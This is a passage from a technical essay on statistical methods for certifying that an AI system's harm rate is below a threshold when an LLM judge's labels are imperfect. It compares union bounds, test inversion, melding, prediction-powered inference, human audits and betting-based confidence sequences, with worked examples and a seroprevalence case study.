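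To subtract some of the false alarms, the evaluator also needs a lower bound f_L on the false positive rate, from the m0 harmless calibration outputs. It has to be a lower bound because subtracting too much would make the system look safer than it is. Each of the three bounds now gets an error probability of α/3. If all three are right,

p_U ≥ p = sθ + f(1 − θ) ≥ s_L θ + f_L(1 − θ) = f_L + (s_L − f_L)θ,

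and solving for θ gives the three-part bound

θ ≤ (p_U − f_L) / (s_L − f_L).

The last step divides by s_L − f_L, so the evaluator can use the bound only if s_L exceeds f_L, though the proof doesn't assume that the true s exceeds the true f. If p_U is below f_L, the bound is negative, and it makes sense to withhold the certificate, as with a negative Rogan–Gladen estimate.

Suppose the judge raises 60 flags, and in testing it caught 45 of 50 harms and raised 5 false alarms on 1,000 harmless outputs. The flag rate is then bounded above by 0.787%, and the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate are bounded below by 77.1% and 0.146%. Together these give an upper bound of 0.83% on the harm rate, compared with 0.99% from two counts. The evaluator could have certified with up to 71 flags instead of 60. The normal-approximation test allowed 97 on the same data, and a test with s and f known exactly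 would allow about 120.

The extra count does not always help. With one false alarm on 200 harmless outputs, f_L is only 0.008%, too little to make up for dividing α by three, and the three-part bound is 1.01%. The two-part bound is 0.99%, which is low enough for a certificate. The evaluator has to choose between the two bounds in advance, because computing both and keeping the smaller increases the chance of a false certificate. A guaranteed bound is also not always more cautious than an approximate one. The normal-approximation test gave no certificate on these same data, because it had to estimate f from 200 outputs and did not use the fact that f can't be negative.

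A judge with more false alarms needs many more outputs labeled harmless. Suppose s = 90%, f = 2% and the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. In 10,000 outputs the judge flags about 209, of which about 200 are false alarms. The table gives the upper bound on θ when every count equals its expected value and the judge has caught 45 of 50 known harms.

| Harmless calibration outputs | False alarms among them | Bound with 10,000 judged outputs | Bound with 1 million judged outputs |
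|---|---|---|---|
| none (two-part bound) | – | 3.06% | 2.71% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.64% | 1.25% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1.35% | 0.96% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.08% | 0.69% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 0.83% | 0.43% |

With 10,000 judged outputs, even 5,000 harmless labels are not enough to certify a rate below 1% for a system whose true rate is 0.1%. More harmful examples would not solve the problem, because the uncertainty is about how many of the flags are false, and only harmless outputs can be used to estimate that. Even if the evaluator knew s exactly, the bound with 1,000 harmless labels and a million judged outputs would fall only from 1.25% to 1.07%.

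### Testing every possible judge

Union bounds are looser than necessary because they allow for large errors in all three estimates at once, all making the harm rate look lower. This rarely happens when the estimates are independent. A tighter bound has to use the joint probability of the three counts.

One approach is to test the hypothesis that θ equals τ. For any given pair of values for s and f, this hypothesis fixes p at f + (s − f)τ, so all three counts have known binomial distributions and the evaluator can compute the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. Because the true pair is unknown, the evaluator repeats the calculation for every pair with s above f and certifies only if the largest probability is at most α. The search includes the true pair, so the largest probability is never smaller than the one for the true pair, and the Type-I error is at most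 α at any sample size. Repeating the test for every possible true rate, which is called test inversion, gives a confidence interval, as it did for Clopper–Pearson.

DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, developed a version for antibody surveys, where the share of people who have had a disease takes the place of θ. They measure how favourable a result is by p̂ − f̂ − (ŝ − f̂)θ0, where θ0 is the rate under test. At θ0 = τ, this is the observed flag rate minus the corrected threshold τ̂′, which is the comparison Feng and colleagues make. However, DiCiccio and colleagues do not take the cut-off from a normal curve.

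A search over every pair includes judges that the calibration data have ruled out, and some of these make the counts very variable. In DiCiccio and colleagues' example, the upper cut-off at a flag rate of 5% is about four times as large as at the flag rate that best fits the data. Berger and Boos published a method in 1994 that avoids this problem by narrowing the search. The evaluator first computes a confidence set that contains the true values of the unknown rates with probability 1 − γ, for a small γ such as 0.1%. The evaluator then searches only inside that set and adds γ to the largest probability found, which accounts for the chance that the set missed the true values. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) describes the method for comparing two proportions and notes that it usually gives smaller p-values than the full search.

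Even a restricted search covers infinitely many pairs, so a computer can check only some of them. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) takes these steps.

1. Compute a 99.9% confidence interval for each of p, s and f.
2. For a candidate true rate, lay a fine grid over the combinations of p, s and f that lie within the three intervals and are consistent with that rate.
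3. At each grid point, simulate a large number of data sets and record how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.
4. Reject the candidate if the largest of these proportions is below 4.7%, which is 5% less 0.1% for each of the three intervals.

They call the interval exact and say that it has the promised coverage at any sample size, ignoring error from the simulation and the grid. That error can be made small, but the proof does not bound it. In one of their simulations, with 3,324 negative samples and a test that never gave false positives, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 93.2% of the time. With 1,000 simulated data sets, the shortfall may be chance, but a guarantee of at most 5% error is meant to rule out shortfalls of this kind.

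DiCiccio and colleagues close this gap by dividing the confidence set into small boxes and computing the probability at the least favourable combination of each box's edges, rather than at one point in the box. Because their statistic moves in a single direction as each count rises, that combination is at least as unfavourable as any point in the box. A coarse grid therefore widens the interval but never invalidates it, and their Theorem 3.1 proves that the Type-I error stays within its limit at any sample size. Without this correction, their intervals would be only about 3.5% shorter.

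Cai and colleagues tried fixing some of the unknown rates at their estimated values, which makes the search much faster. Fixing s alone did little harm when the disease was rare. When they fixed both s and the flag rate, coverage fell as low as 46% for a test with no false positives, because the fixed values were often incompatible with the true prevalence. The full search takes about half a minute on a desktop computer, so an evaluator who needs a single certificate has little reason to use this shortcut.

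### Melding

Melding is much simpler to compute, and its upper bound is usually smaller. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, use the fact that each Clopper–Pearson bound is a percentile of a beta distribution. They draw random values from those distributions, whereas the union bound takes one extreme percentile from each. The steps for an upper bound on a harm rate are as follows.

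1. Draw p* from a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.
2. Draw s* from a beta distribution with parameters h and m1 − h + 1, and f* from one with parameters g and m0 − g + 1. (If g is zero, f* is always zero.)
3. Compute θ* = (p* − f*)/(s* − f*), replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
4. Repeat many thousands of times. The 95th percentile of θ* is the upper bound.

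The draws are conservative for each parameter, so p* tends to be slightly high and s* and f* slightly low. When s* is at or below f*, Bayer and colleagues' formula sets θ* to 0. This hardly matters for a good antibody test, but a judge that flagged harmless outputs more often than harmful ones would produce an upper bound of zero and an automatic certificate. An evaluator should therefore set θ* to 1 in those draws.

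With 60 flags, 45 of 50 harms caught and 5 false alarms on 1,000 harmless outputs, melding gives an upper bound of about 0.51%, compared with 0.83% for the three-part bound. When there are only two counts, melding can also replace the union bound, by taking the 95th percentile of p*/s*. This lowers the two-part bound from 0.99% to 0.86%. With 18 of 20 harms caught, the bound falls from 1.13% to 0.92%, so the evaluator could issue a certificate that the union bound would have ruled out.

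However, nobody has proved that a melded bound achieves its stated coverage. Fay, Proschan and Brittain (2014) introduced melding for two samples in *Combining One-Sample Confidence Procedures for Inference in the Two-Sample Case* and conjectured that melding two valid intervals always gives a valid one. Frey and Zhang (2024) disproved this in *Melded Confidence Intervals Do Not Provide Guaranteed Coverage*, showing that a melded 95% upper bound on the difference between two medians guarantees only 88.3% coverage when both samples have 20 members.

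The binomial case differs from the case of medians, however, and has held up so far. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (Fay, Mateja and Grieco, 2026) reports that extensive numerical calculations have not found a pair of binomial rates for which a one-sided 95% melded bound has coverage below 95%. This is good evidence for the melded p*/s*, which uses two binomial counts. There is less evidence for the version with three counts. Bayer and colleagues tested it by simulation, with 100 people surveyed, 60 samples to estimate sensitivity, 300 to estimate specificity, and true rates between 0.5% and 2%. Coverage was always close to 95% or higher.

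In those simulations, melding did better than the Lang–Reiczigel interval only at the lower limit. Both methods put the upper limit, which is the one that matters for certification, below the true rate about equally often. Melding's upper limit has an advantage when there are fewer harmful examples. When the judge with s = 70% catches five out of five, the melded upper bound is about 6.4%, and the evaluator withholds the certificate. For the judge with s = 40%, the chance of a false certificate is about 1% with melding, compared with 8.5% for Lang–Reiczigel.

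### The Santa Clara survey

All these methods have been or can be applied to one well-known data set. In early April 2020, a team at Stanford tested about 3,300 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive. The team estimated in a preprint that the county had more than fifty times as many infections as diagnosed cases, and both the estimate and its confidence intervals drew heavy criticism. The difficulty was that the test's false positive rate might have been nearly as high as 1.5%. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when the harm rate is low.

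DiCiccio and colleagues reanalysed the survey using the counts in the first preprint. The test had been positive for 2 of 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic and for 103 of 122 samples from confirmed patients. Correcting the raw rate for the test's errors gives an estimate of 1.2%. They computed 95% intervals by several methods, then checked each method on simulated surveys of the same size, with true rates equal to the estimates.

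| Method | Lower and upper limit | Coverage in simulation | Average length, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.3% to 2.2% | 90.4% | 1.85 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.1% | 89.5% | 1.86 |
| Test inversion at the best-fitting error rates | 0.0% to 2.1% | 95.1% | 1.86 |
| Test inversion with proof, γ = 1% | 0.0% to 2.6% | 99.8% | 2.59 |
| Test inversion with proof, γ = 0.01% | 0.0% to 2.8% | 99.9% | 2.83 |
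| Three-part union bound | 0.1% to 2.8% | 100.0% | 2.70 |

The normal approximation is the interval based on Rogan and Gladen's variance. The percentile bootstrap simulates new data from the estimated rates, recomputes the corrected estimate each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. The third row comes from a test that re-estimates the unknown error rates for each candidate prevalence, without searching for the worst case. This test has no guarantee at small sample sizes.

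The public argument was about the lower limit on the share of the county that had been infected. The normal approximation put it at 0.3%, but most of the more careful methods put it close to zero. A certificate depends on the upper limit, which ranges from 2.1% to 2.8% in the table. Any of the first three methods would have let someone certify that fewer than 2.5% of the county had antibodies, but none of the last three would have.

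The two-part bound does surprisingly well here, giving about 2.7% with the same 2.5% error probability as the upper limits in the table. It ignores the 401 negative samples, but with only two false positives among them, the lower bound on the false positive rate is so low that subtracting it would barely reduce the result. Melding gives limits of 0% and about 2.1% on the same counts, so its upper limit matches those of the approximate methods.

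Cai and colleagues, who include two members of the survey team, analysed the same survey with slightly different counts and then with many more negative samples. With 3 false positives in 371 samples, test inversion gave an interval of 0% to 2.06%, and the bootstrap gave 0% to 1.93%. A normal approximation, computed on a logarithmic scale to avoid negative values, gave 0.20% to 3.50%, which is wider than the interval they call exact. With 16 false positives in 3,324 samples, test inversion gave 0.68% to 1.87%, and the bootstrap gave nearly the same limits, 0.66% to 1.84%. Adding negative samples narrowed the test-inversion interval more than switching to the bootstrap did.

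The people tested were volunteers, and none of these figures is adjusted for that. When Cai and colleagues weighted the larger data set to match the county's population, the estimate rose from 1.24% to 2.87% and the upper limit rose to more than 5%, a bigger change than any in the table.

### What the guarantee costs

In the Santa Clara simulations, the intervals with a proven guarantee were 40% to 53% longer than those from the normal approximation. Interval length shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample sizes, so throwing away half the data would have lengthened the normal intervals by about as much. The guaranteed intervals missed the true rate at most 0.2% of the time, compared with almost 10% for the normal approximation. The evaluator had asked for 5%, so much of the extra length gave more protection than requested.

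How much the search over error rates lengthens the interval depends heavily on the judge. Cai and colleagues simulated a true rate of 1.2% with 371 negative samples. When the judge's false positive rate was 0.4%, the normal approximation covered the truth 88.6% of the time with an average length of 1.7 points. The search covered it 98.2% of the time with a length of 1.9 points, only 0.2 points longer. When the judge had no false positives, the normal approximation happened to cover the truth 94.8% of the time with a length of 0.8 points, and the search needed 1.5 points. An evaluator with 371 negative samples can't tell these two judges apart, and so can't know which case applies.

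The next table compares the bounds on the running example, where the judge flags 60 of 10,000 outputs, catches 45 of 50 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 harmless outputs.

| Method | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Evidence that the error stays within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lang–Reiczigel | 0.49% | Simulation; fails with very few harmful examples |
| Melding, three counts | 0.51% | Simulation |
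| Three-part union bound | 0.83% | Proof |
| Melding, two counts | 0.86% | Extensive numerical checks |
| Two-part union bound | 0.99% | Proof |

All five bounds would support a certificate at 1%, but only the first two would support one at 0.75%. To certify 0.75%, the evaluator must either collect more labels or rely on a method without a proof. Melding is the better of the two unproved methods, because its bound is almost as tight as Lang–Reiczigel's and remains valid in the small-sample case where Lang–Reiczigel fails. It would be reasonable for tracking a system from one version to the next. A certificate, though, must hold in the worst case, and Frey and Zhang's result shows that a method can pass many simulations that all miss its worst case.

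The more elaborate of the proved methods improve little on the simpler ones. In the Santa Clara simulations, the best test-inversion interval was 4% shorter than the three-part union bound, which can be computed in a spreadsheet. An evaluator whose judge has a low false positive rate can start with the two-part bound and use the whole labelling budget on harmful examples. If the false positive rate is close to the threshold or above it, only the three-part bound of the two can succeed, and most of the labels have to go to harmless outputs.

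## Using the judge together with random human audits

All the bounds so far assume that the judge has the same s and f on the outputs under test as the evaluator measured on the calibration set, and they can fail if it doesn't. An evaluator who can get some human labels for every new system doesn't need this assumption. Reviewers label a random sample of the system's outputs, and the judge only helps to choose the sample or reduce the random error. A bad judge then makes a certificate harder to get without making a false one more likely.

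### Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs separately

The simplest design splits the outputs by the judge's verdict. Suppose again that the judge flags 60 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read all 60, plus a random 500 of the 9,940 that the judge did not flag. The share of harmful outputs is then at most

w_F U_F + w_N U_N,

where w_F = 0.6% and w_N = 99.4% are the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups, and U_F and U_N are upper bounds on the harm rate within each. If reviewers had only sampled the flagged group, each bound would get an error probability of α/2. Since they have read all of it, U_F is simply the rate they found, and the whole 5% can go to U_N.

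Suppose that 10 of the 60 flagged outputs are harmful, about what one would expect from a judge with s = 90% and f = 0.5%, and that none of the 500 randomly sampled unflagged outputs are. If 58 or more of the 9,940 unflagged outputs were harmful, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at most 57 are harmful. Adding the 10 flagged ones gives at most 67 harmful outputs in 10,000, or 0.67%, so the evaluator can certify a rate below 1%.

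Reviewers have seen only 10 of those 67 harms. The other 57 are possible harms that the sample was too small to rule out. A better judge would not lower the 57, because the calculation does not use the judge's accuracy. If reviewers labeled 1,000 unflagged outputs instead of 500 and still found no harms, the 57 would fall to 28. A single harm among the 500 would raise it to 92, bringing the total to 102, which is too high for a certificate.

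Reading the flagged outputs is still worthwhile. In the first section, a jumpy judge and a lenient one each flagged about 60 outputs, though the jumpy judge's set contained 11 harmful outputs and the lenient judge's contained 125. Reviewers would find about 10 harms among the jumpy judge's flags and about 50 among the lenient judge's. For the lenient judge, the total would be at least 107 even if the unflagged sample were clean, so the evaluator would correctly withhold the certificate, since the true rate is 1.25%. With 60 flags and a clean sample of 500, the evaluator can certify if at most 42 of the flagged outputs are harmful.

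With only 11 harmful outputs in 10,000, the two-group audit is hardly better than giving reviewers 560 random outputs and ignoring the judge. A random 560 would contain no harms more than half the time, and would then give a bound of 0.51%. The judge helps more when the system does some harm and the judge catches most of it, because reviewers can then count most of the harms exactly in the flagged group. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful and the judge flags 36 of them. The plain random audit allows a certificate only if it finds at most one harm, which happens 34% of the time. The two-group audit gives a bound of 0.93% whenever the unflagged sample misses the other four harms, which happens 81% of the time.

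### These outputs or the system that made them

The 0.67% bounds the share of harmful outputs among these 10,000, which would be the right number for publishing them as a dataset. A certificate for the chatbot is a claim about the process that produced them, and another 10,000 outputs from that process could contain more harms.

If reviewers labelled all 10,000 and found 11 harms, they would know the first rate exactly (0.11%), but the 95% upper bound on the second would still be 0.18%.

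For the two-group audit, the claim about the process needs two bounds. Ten of 10,000 random outputs were both flagged and harmful, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.18% on the rate of such outputs. None of 500 random unflagged outputs was harmful, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.74% on the rate of missed harms. The two bounds add up to 0.92%. Because the second bound is much larger, splitting the error probability unevenly lowers the total. If the evaluator decides in advance to assign 4.5% to the second bound and 0.5% to the first, the sum falls to 0.83%. The three-part bound of the previous section was also 0.83%, but it used 1,050 calibration labels and required the judge's error rates to be the same on the calibration set and the system being tested. The advantage of the three-part bound is that an evaluator may be able to reuse the calibration set for the next system, while an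 audit needs new labels each time.

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on a fixed pool of test items, handles the two claims separately and divides α between them. To get from the pool of N items to the population, it widens the interval on each side by

√[ ln(2/α₂) / (2N) ],

where α₂ is the part of α reserved for this step. The paper describes the correction as small or even negligible for large pools. That is true for an accuracy score near 70% but not for a harm rate near 1%. With N = 10,000 and α₂ = 2.5%, the correction is 1.5 percentage points, more than the whole threshold. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance that any rate could have, whereas a rate near zero has a very small one. Binomial bounds like those above are much tighter for rare harms.

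### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge to adjust the result of a plain random audit, whereas the two-group audit uses it to organise the sampling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few hard-to-obtain measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. It is closely related to the difference estimator, an old technique from survey sampling.

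Suppose that reviewers label m random outputs and that the judge labels these and another n. Let ȳ be the share of the m that reviewers call harmful, p̂_m the share of the same m that the judge flags, and p̂_n the share of the other n that it flags. The estimate of the true rate is

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂_n − p̂_m).

The term in brackets is the difference between two estimates of the same flag rate p, so it averages zero. Adding any fixed multiple of it therefore leaves the estimate right on average, however bad the judge is. The adjustment is useful because ȳ and p̂_m come from the same outputs. If the audit includes too many harmful outputs, ȳ will be too high, but a good judge will also flag too many of the audited outputs, so p̂_m will exceed p̂_n and the adjustment will lower the estimate.

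Angelopoulos and colleagues set λ to 1. With an inaccurate judge, this can be worse than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses λ from the data to make the variance as small as possible. Setting λ to 0 gives back the human-only estimate, so in large samples the best λ can never do worse than that. For harmful-or-harmless labels, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value as

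λ* = [n/(n + m)] · θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)].

If J is zero, λ* is also zero, so a useless judge has no effect on the estimate. When n is much larger than m, λ* is close to the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful.

For the jumpy judge, λ* is about 0.16, since only one in six of its flags is correct. If the evaluator used λ = 1, each false alarm would count as a whole harm, and the part of the variance that comes from the human sample would be 4.6 times as large as with no judge. With λ*, it is 15% smaller than with no judge. For the lenient judge, whose flags are mostly correct, λ* is about 0.83 and the variance falls by 33%. The lenient judge is more useful here even though it misses 60% of harms, because a missed harm leaves the human estimate unchanged, while false alarms add noise.

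### How efficient these estimates are

Chen and colleagues compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random sample of human labels. They proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than plain prediction-powered inference (λ = 1), unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has a smaller variance still. In large samples, it equals the maximum-likelihood estimate and has the lowest variance theoretically possible for data of this kind.

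In simulations with 2,000 outputs and human labels for 1% to 10% of them, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, so the simulations don't show how any of these intervals behave near 1%.

Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used a tenth of the votes for calibration. Nominal 90% intervals had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain version and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are nearly useless, since a win rate has to lie between 0 and 1. But the textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The two judges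 had a J between 0.14 and 0.46 on these votes and seem to have added no precision.

Feng and colleagues reached a similar ranking for certification. They compared their own test with several prediction-powered tests, which usually certified more of the systems whose harm rate was below the threshold, especially when the judge was poor. They accept this loss of power because their test reports the judge's s and f, which help an evaluator diagnose and choose judges. I find this a weak reason to prefer their test, since an evaluator with the same labels can compute ŝ and f̂ and still base the certificate on the more powerful test.

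None of the prediction-powered tests matched a version of Feng and colleagues' test that is given the exact values of s and f. Feng and colleagues suggest that modelling the judge might close this gap. Chen and colleagues' result implies that this would help little in large samples, because PPI++ already uses all the information about θ in the human and judge labels. Any further gain has to come from more information, such as the judge's confidence scores or error rates measured on other data.

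The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues draw the calibration set at random from the system's own outputs, so at a true harm rate of 1% it contains very few harmful outputs. Unlike prediction-powered inference, a Rogan–Gladen correction can also use harmful examples collected elsewhere, but its validity then depends on whether the judge's error rates on those examples also hold for the system's outputs.

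### Versions that hold at finite sample sizes

The usual prediction-powered intervals, including those from PPI++, use normal approximations and are valid only in the limit of large samples. For rare harms, this is as dangerous as it was for the Rogan–Gladen interval. Suppose the true rate is 1.25%, reviewers audit 100 random outputs, and the lenient judge labels 10,000 more. There is a 43% chance that the judge and the reviewers agree on all 100. If they do and λ = 1, the judge's estimated error and its estimated variance are both zero. The upper bound is then the bound on the raw flag rate, about 0.73%, and the evaluator falsely certifies that the harm rate is below 1%. Tuning λ does not solve the problem. If the audit contains no harms, which happens 28% of the time, the estimated λ and the human mean are both zero, and the normal approximation puts the upper bound at zero.

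Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version that is valid at any sample size. It computes one confidence interval for the flag rate and another for the average difference between the judge's labels and the reviewers', splits α between them, and combines their endpoints. Both intervals require only that the quantities be bounded: a flag is 0 or 1, and the difference lies between −1 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the intervals with a betting-based method, which many newer audit designs also use.

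To test whether θ is at or above τ, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each output being harmless. Each human label multiplies the money by

1 + b(τ − Y),

where Y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and b is a stake that the gambler picks before seeing the label. If θ is at or above τ, the odds are fair at best, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. An evaluator with α = 5% can certify once it reaches 20. Statisticians call the amount of money an *e-value*.

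The largest stake that can't lead to debt is 1/(1 − τ). With τ = 1% and this stake, the money grows from 1 to 20 after 299 harmless outputs, the same number the binomial test requires, but one harmful output reduces it to zero. With half that stake, the money takes 595 harmless outputs to reach 20, and each harmful output halves it.

The choice of stake therefore matters a great deal when harms are rare. The algorithm published by Angelopoulos and colleagues never stakes more than half the maximum. If the judge and the reviewers agree on all 500 audited outputs, it only shows, at 95% confidence, that the judge's net undercount is below about 1.5 percentage points. Counting missed harms directly in the same 500 outputs shows that their rate is below 0.6%. The betting method is valid for any bounded quantity, but an evaluator with yes-or-no labels will often get tighter results from the binomial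 bounds of the two-group audit.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) uses the judge's predictions in the bets themselves. When an output isn't audited, the gambler settles the bet with the predicted label. When it is audited, the gambler uses the predicted result plus a correction. The correction is the true result minus the predicted one, divided by the probability of the audit. On average this gives the same multiplier as the true label would, so the 5% limit still holds with any predictor. The evaluator can also retrain the predictor as labels come in.

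The correction must never make the money negative, so if the multiplier for one bet can range from a to c, reviewers must audit each output with a probability of at least 1 − a/c. At the maximum stake, a is zero, so they would have to audit every output. If they audit only 5% of outputs, the stake can be at most about a twentieth of the maximum. At τ = 1%, each output that looks harmless then multiplies the money by 1.0005. The money reaches 20 after about 6,000 such outputs in a row, and reviewers will have audited about 300 of them.

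A method that makes no assumption about the judge has to allow for a judge that never flags anything. In that case, all the evidence comes from the human labels, so certifying a harm rate below 1% takes at least 299 of them, the same as without a judge.

Csillag and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts forest types from map data, with labels for about 0.5% of the predictions. They tested whether the model's error rate had risen more than a set tolerance above its earlier level. When they gradually corrupted the labels, their e-value passed 20 much sooner than one based on the audited labels alone. Treating the predictions as true labels raised an even earlier alarm, but it was a false one because the error rate hadn't yet crossed the limit. This test assumes the model is good enough and looks for evidence against that assumption. A certificate has to start by assuming the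 model isn't good enough, so an evaluator has to reverse the bets, as in the example above, and can't treat an e-value below 20 in a monitoring test as evidence of safety.

### Audits with unequal probabilities

The two-group audit reviewed every flagged output and a random sample of about 5% of the unflagged ones. An evaluator can also vary the chance of review more finely, for example by raising it for long conversations or for outputs where the judge's confidence was low. The evaluator must know each output's chance of review, and none can be zero.

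Let φ_i be the probability that reviewers audit output i, and let R_i be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Let μ_i be a prediction, from the judge's label and anything else known about the output, of the probability that it is harmful. The *augmented inverse-probability-weighted* estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ μ_i + (R_i/φ_i)(Y_i − μ_i) ].

Every output contributes its prediction. An audited output also contributes its prediction error divided by φ_i, so that it represents similar outputs that nobody audited.

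The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly wrong. R_i/φ_i averages exactly 1, so the two μ_i terms cancel on average and leave Y_i. Suppose an output is harmful, the model predicts μ = 0, and φ is 5%. The output contributes 0 if it isn't audited (95% of the time) and 20 if it is, for an average of 1. With a good prediction of 0.9, the contributions are 0.9 and 2.9, and the average is again 1. The prediction affects only how much the contributions vary. This argument requires the evaluator to predict each output without using that output's human label.

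*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random human audits as the default whenever there is money for human labels. In its simulation of four AI agents, success-rate estimates corrected with judge error rates measured elsewhere were off by as much as 0.245, while estimates from random audits had a bias below 0.003.

For a given number of labels, the variance is smallest when φ is proportional to √[μ(1 − μ)], the standard deviation of the label, and capped at 1. For the jumpy judge, a flagged output would get about 35 times the audit probability of an unflagged one. With 560 labels, the flagged outputs reach the cap, so the evaluator reviews all 60 of them and 500 of the rest, as in the two-group audit described above.

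The ideal probabilities depend on μ, which the evaluator has to learn. Ameur and colleagues learn it from a first wave of random audits, then use it to set the probabilities for a second. In their simulations, the variance was 7.6% above the ideal with 20,000 episodes and 1.8% above with 500,000. Auditing every episode with the same probability gave a variance only 7.7% above the ideal, so the extra work gained little. The gain should be larger when harms are rare and the judge is accurate, but a learned rule then needs a firm minimum for φ. Otherwise the audits will stop covering outputs that the judge labels harmless, which include the harms it missed.

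The formula gives an estimate, but a certificate also needs an upper bound. The usual bound uses a normal approximation, which has the problems described above. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), which uses a model's uncertainty to choose what humans label, points out that the terms of the sum are bounded whenever the φ_i have a positive minimum. Betting methods therefore give valid intervals at any sample size. In the paper's experiments, these intervals contained the true value more often than their stated confidence level, so they were wider than necessary.

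### Checking the results during an audit

An ordinary bound loses its guarantee if the evaluator recomputes it as human labels slowly arrive and stops as soon as it falls below τ, because each recomputation is another chance for the bound to be wrong.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each output, such that the probability that every interval contains the true rate is at least 1 − α. So the evaluator can check the intervals as often as they like and stop for any reason. Ameur and colleagues construct a confidence sequence from the weighted audit.

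1. Before output t arrives, choose the audit rule and the prediction model, using only earlier data.
2. Let the judge label the output, and audit it with probability φ_t.
3. For each candidate rate θ, compute

   W_t(θ) = μ_t + (R_t/φ_t)(Y_t − μ_t) − θ,

   which is the output's term in the weighted estimate minus the candidate.
4. Multiply the money in one account by 1 + bW_t(θ) and in another by 1 − bW_t(θ). Do this for several stakes b and average all the accounts to get E_t(θ).
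5. Keep the candidates for which E_t(θ) is below 1/α.

The first account in step 4 is a bet that the true rate is above the candidate, and the second is a bet that it is below. If the candidate is the true rate, W_t averages zero and both bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the average of the accounts then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with probability at least 95% the evaluator never rules out the true rate, however often they check. A quantity like E_t, for which this guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops, is called an *e-process*.

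This is Theorem 4 of Ameur and colleagues, and it holds at every sample size. The evaluator must know every φ_t and keep it above a minimum φ_min. The evaluator must also fix the stakes in advance and keep them below φ_min, so that no account can go negative. Finally, every new output must have the same probability of harm, given everything seen so far. Ameur and colleagues say that this last condition holds for one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks. It fails if the developer updates the agent during the audit, if the tasks come in related clusters, or if the evaluator draws without replacement from a small benchmark. CELEUS covers drawing without replacement from a fixed pool, with a correction that depends on which items remain.

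Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes and checked the results after every episode. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence. Some of these failures would not have produced a false certificate, because some intervals must have been too high. But an evaluator who stops at the first favourable result would issue a false certificate whenever an interval's upper limit fell below the threshold while the true rate was above it.

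Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals, so they need more human labels to reach the same width, and this increase can exceed the number of labels the judge saves. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges' outputs with audits that concentrate on uncertain cases. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An ordinary 95% interval from about 385 random votes has the same width without a judge, provided the evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance.

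A certificate needs only the upper bound, so the evaluator can reduce the number of outputs needed by dropping the accounts that bet on a higher rate. Suppose reviewers audit all flagged outputs and 5% of unflagged ones, and τ is 1%. With a stake just under 5% and no harms, the one-sided bet reaches 20 after about 6,000 outputs. The two-sided version needs at least 7,400 because half of its money is bet on a higher rate.

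In the same bet, if the judge flags a harmful output and reviewers confirm it, the evaluator loses about 5% of the money, and roughly 100 harmless outputs win it back. If the judge misses a harm and the audit finds it, the harm counts 20 times because it is weighted by 1/φ, and the evaluator loses nearly all the money. A smaller stake reduces that loss, but the money then takes longer to reach 20. The evaluator has to choose the stakes before the audit starts, so they have to guess how many harms the judge will miss.

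## How many labels are needed, and when a judge is worth using

The methods so far limit how often an unsafe system gets a certificate. Before paying for labels, an evaluator also wants to know how likely a safe system is to get one. This probability is the *power* of the test, or one minus the probability of a Type-II error. It depends on the system's true harm rate. Certifying a rate below 1% is much easier for a system at 0.1% than for one at 0.5%, so every plan starts from a guess at the true rate.

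### What more judging can buy

Theorem 5.2 of Feng and colleagues gives the power of their test. Let C be the part of the variance that comes from the calibration set:

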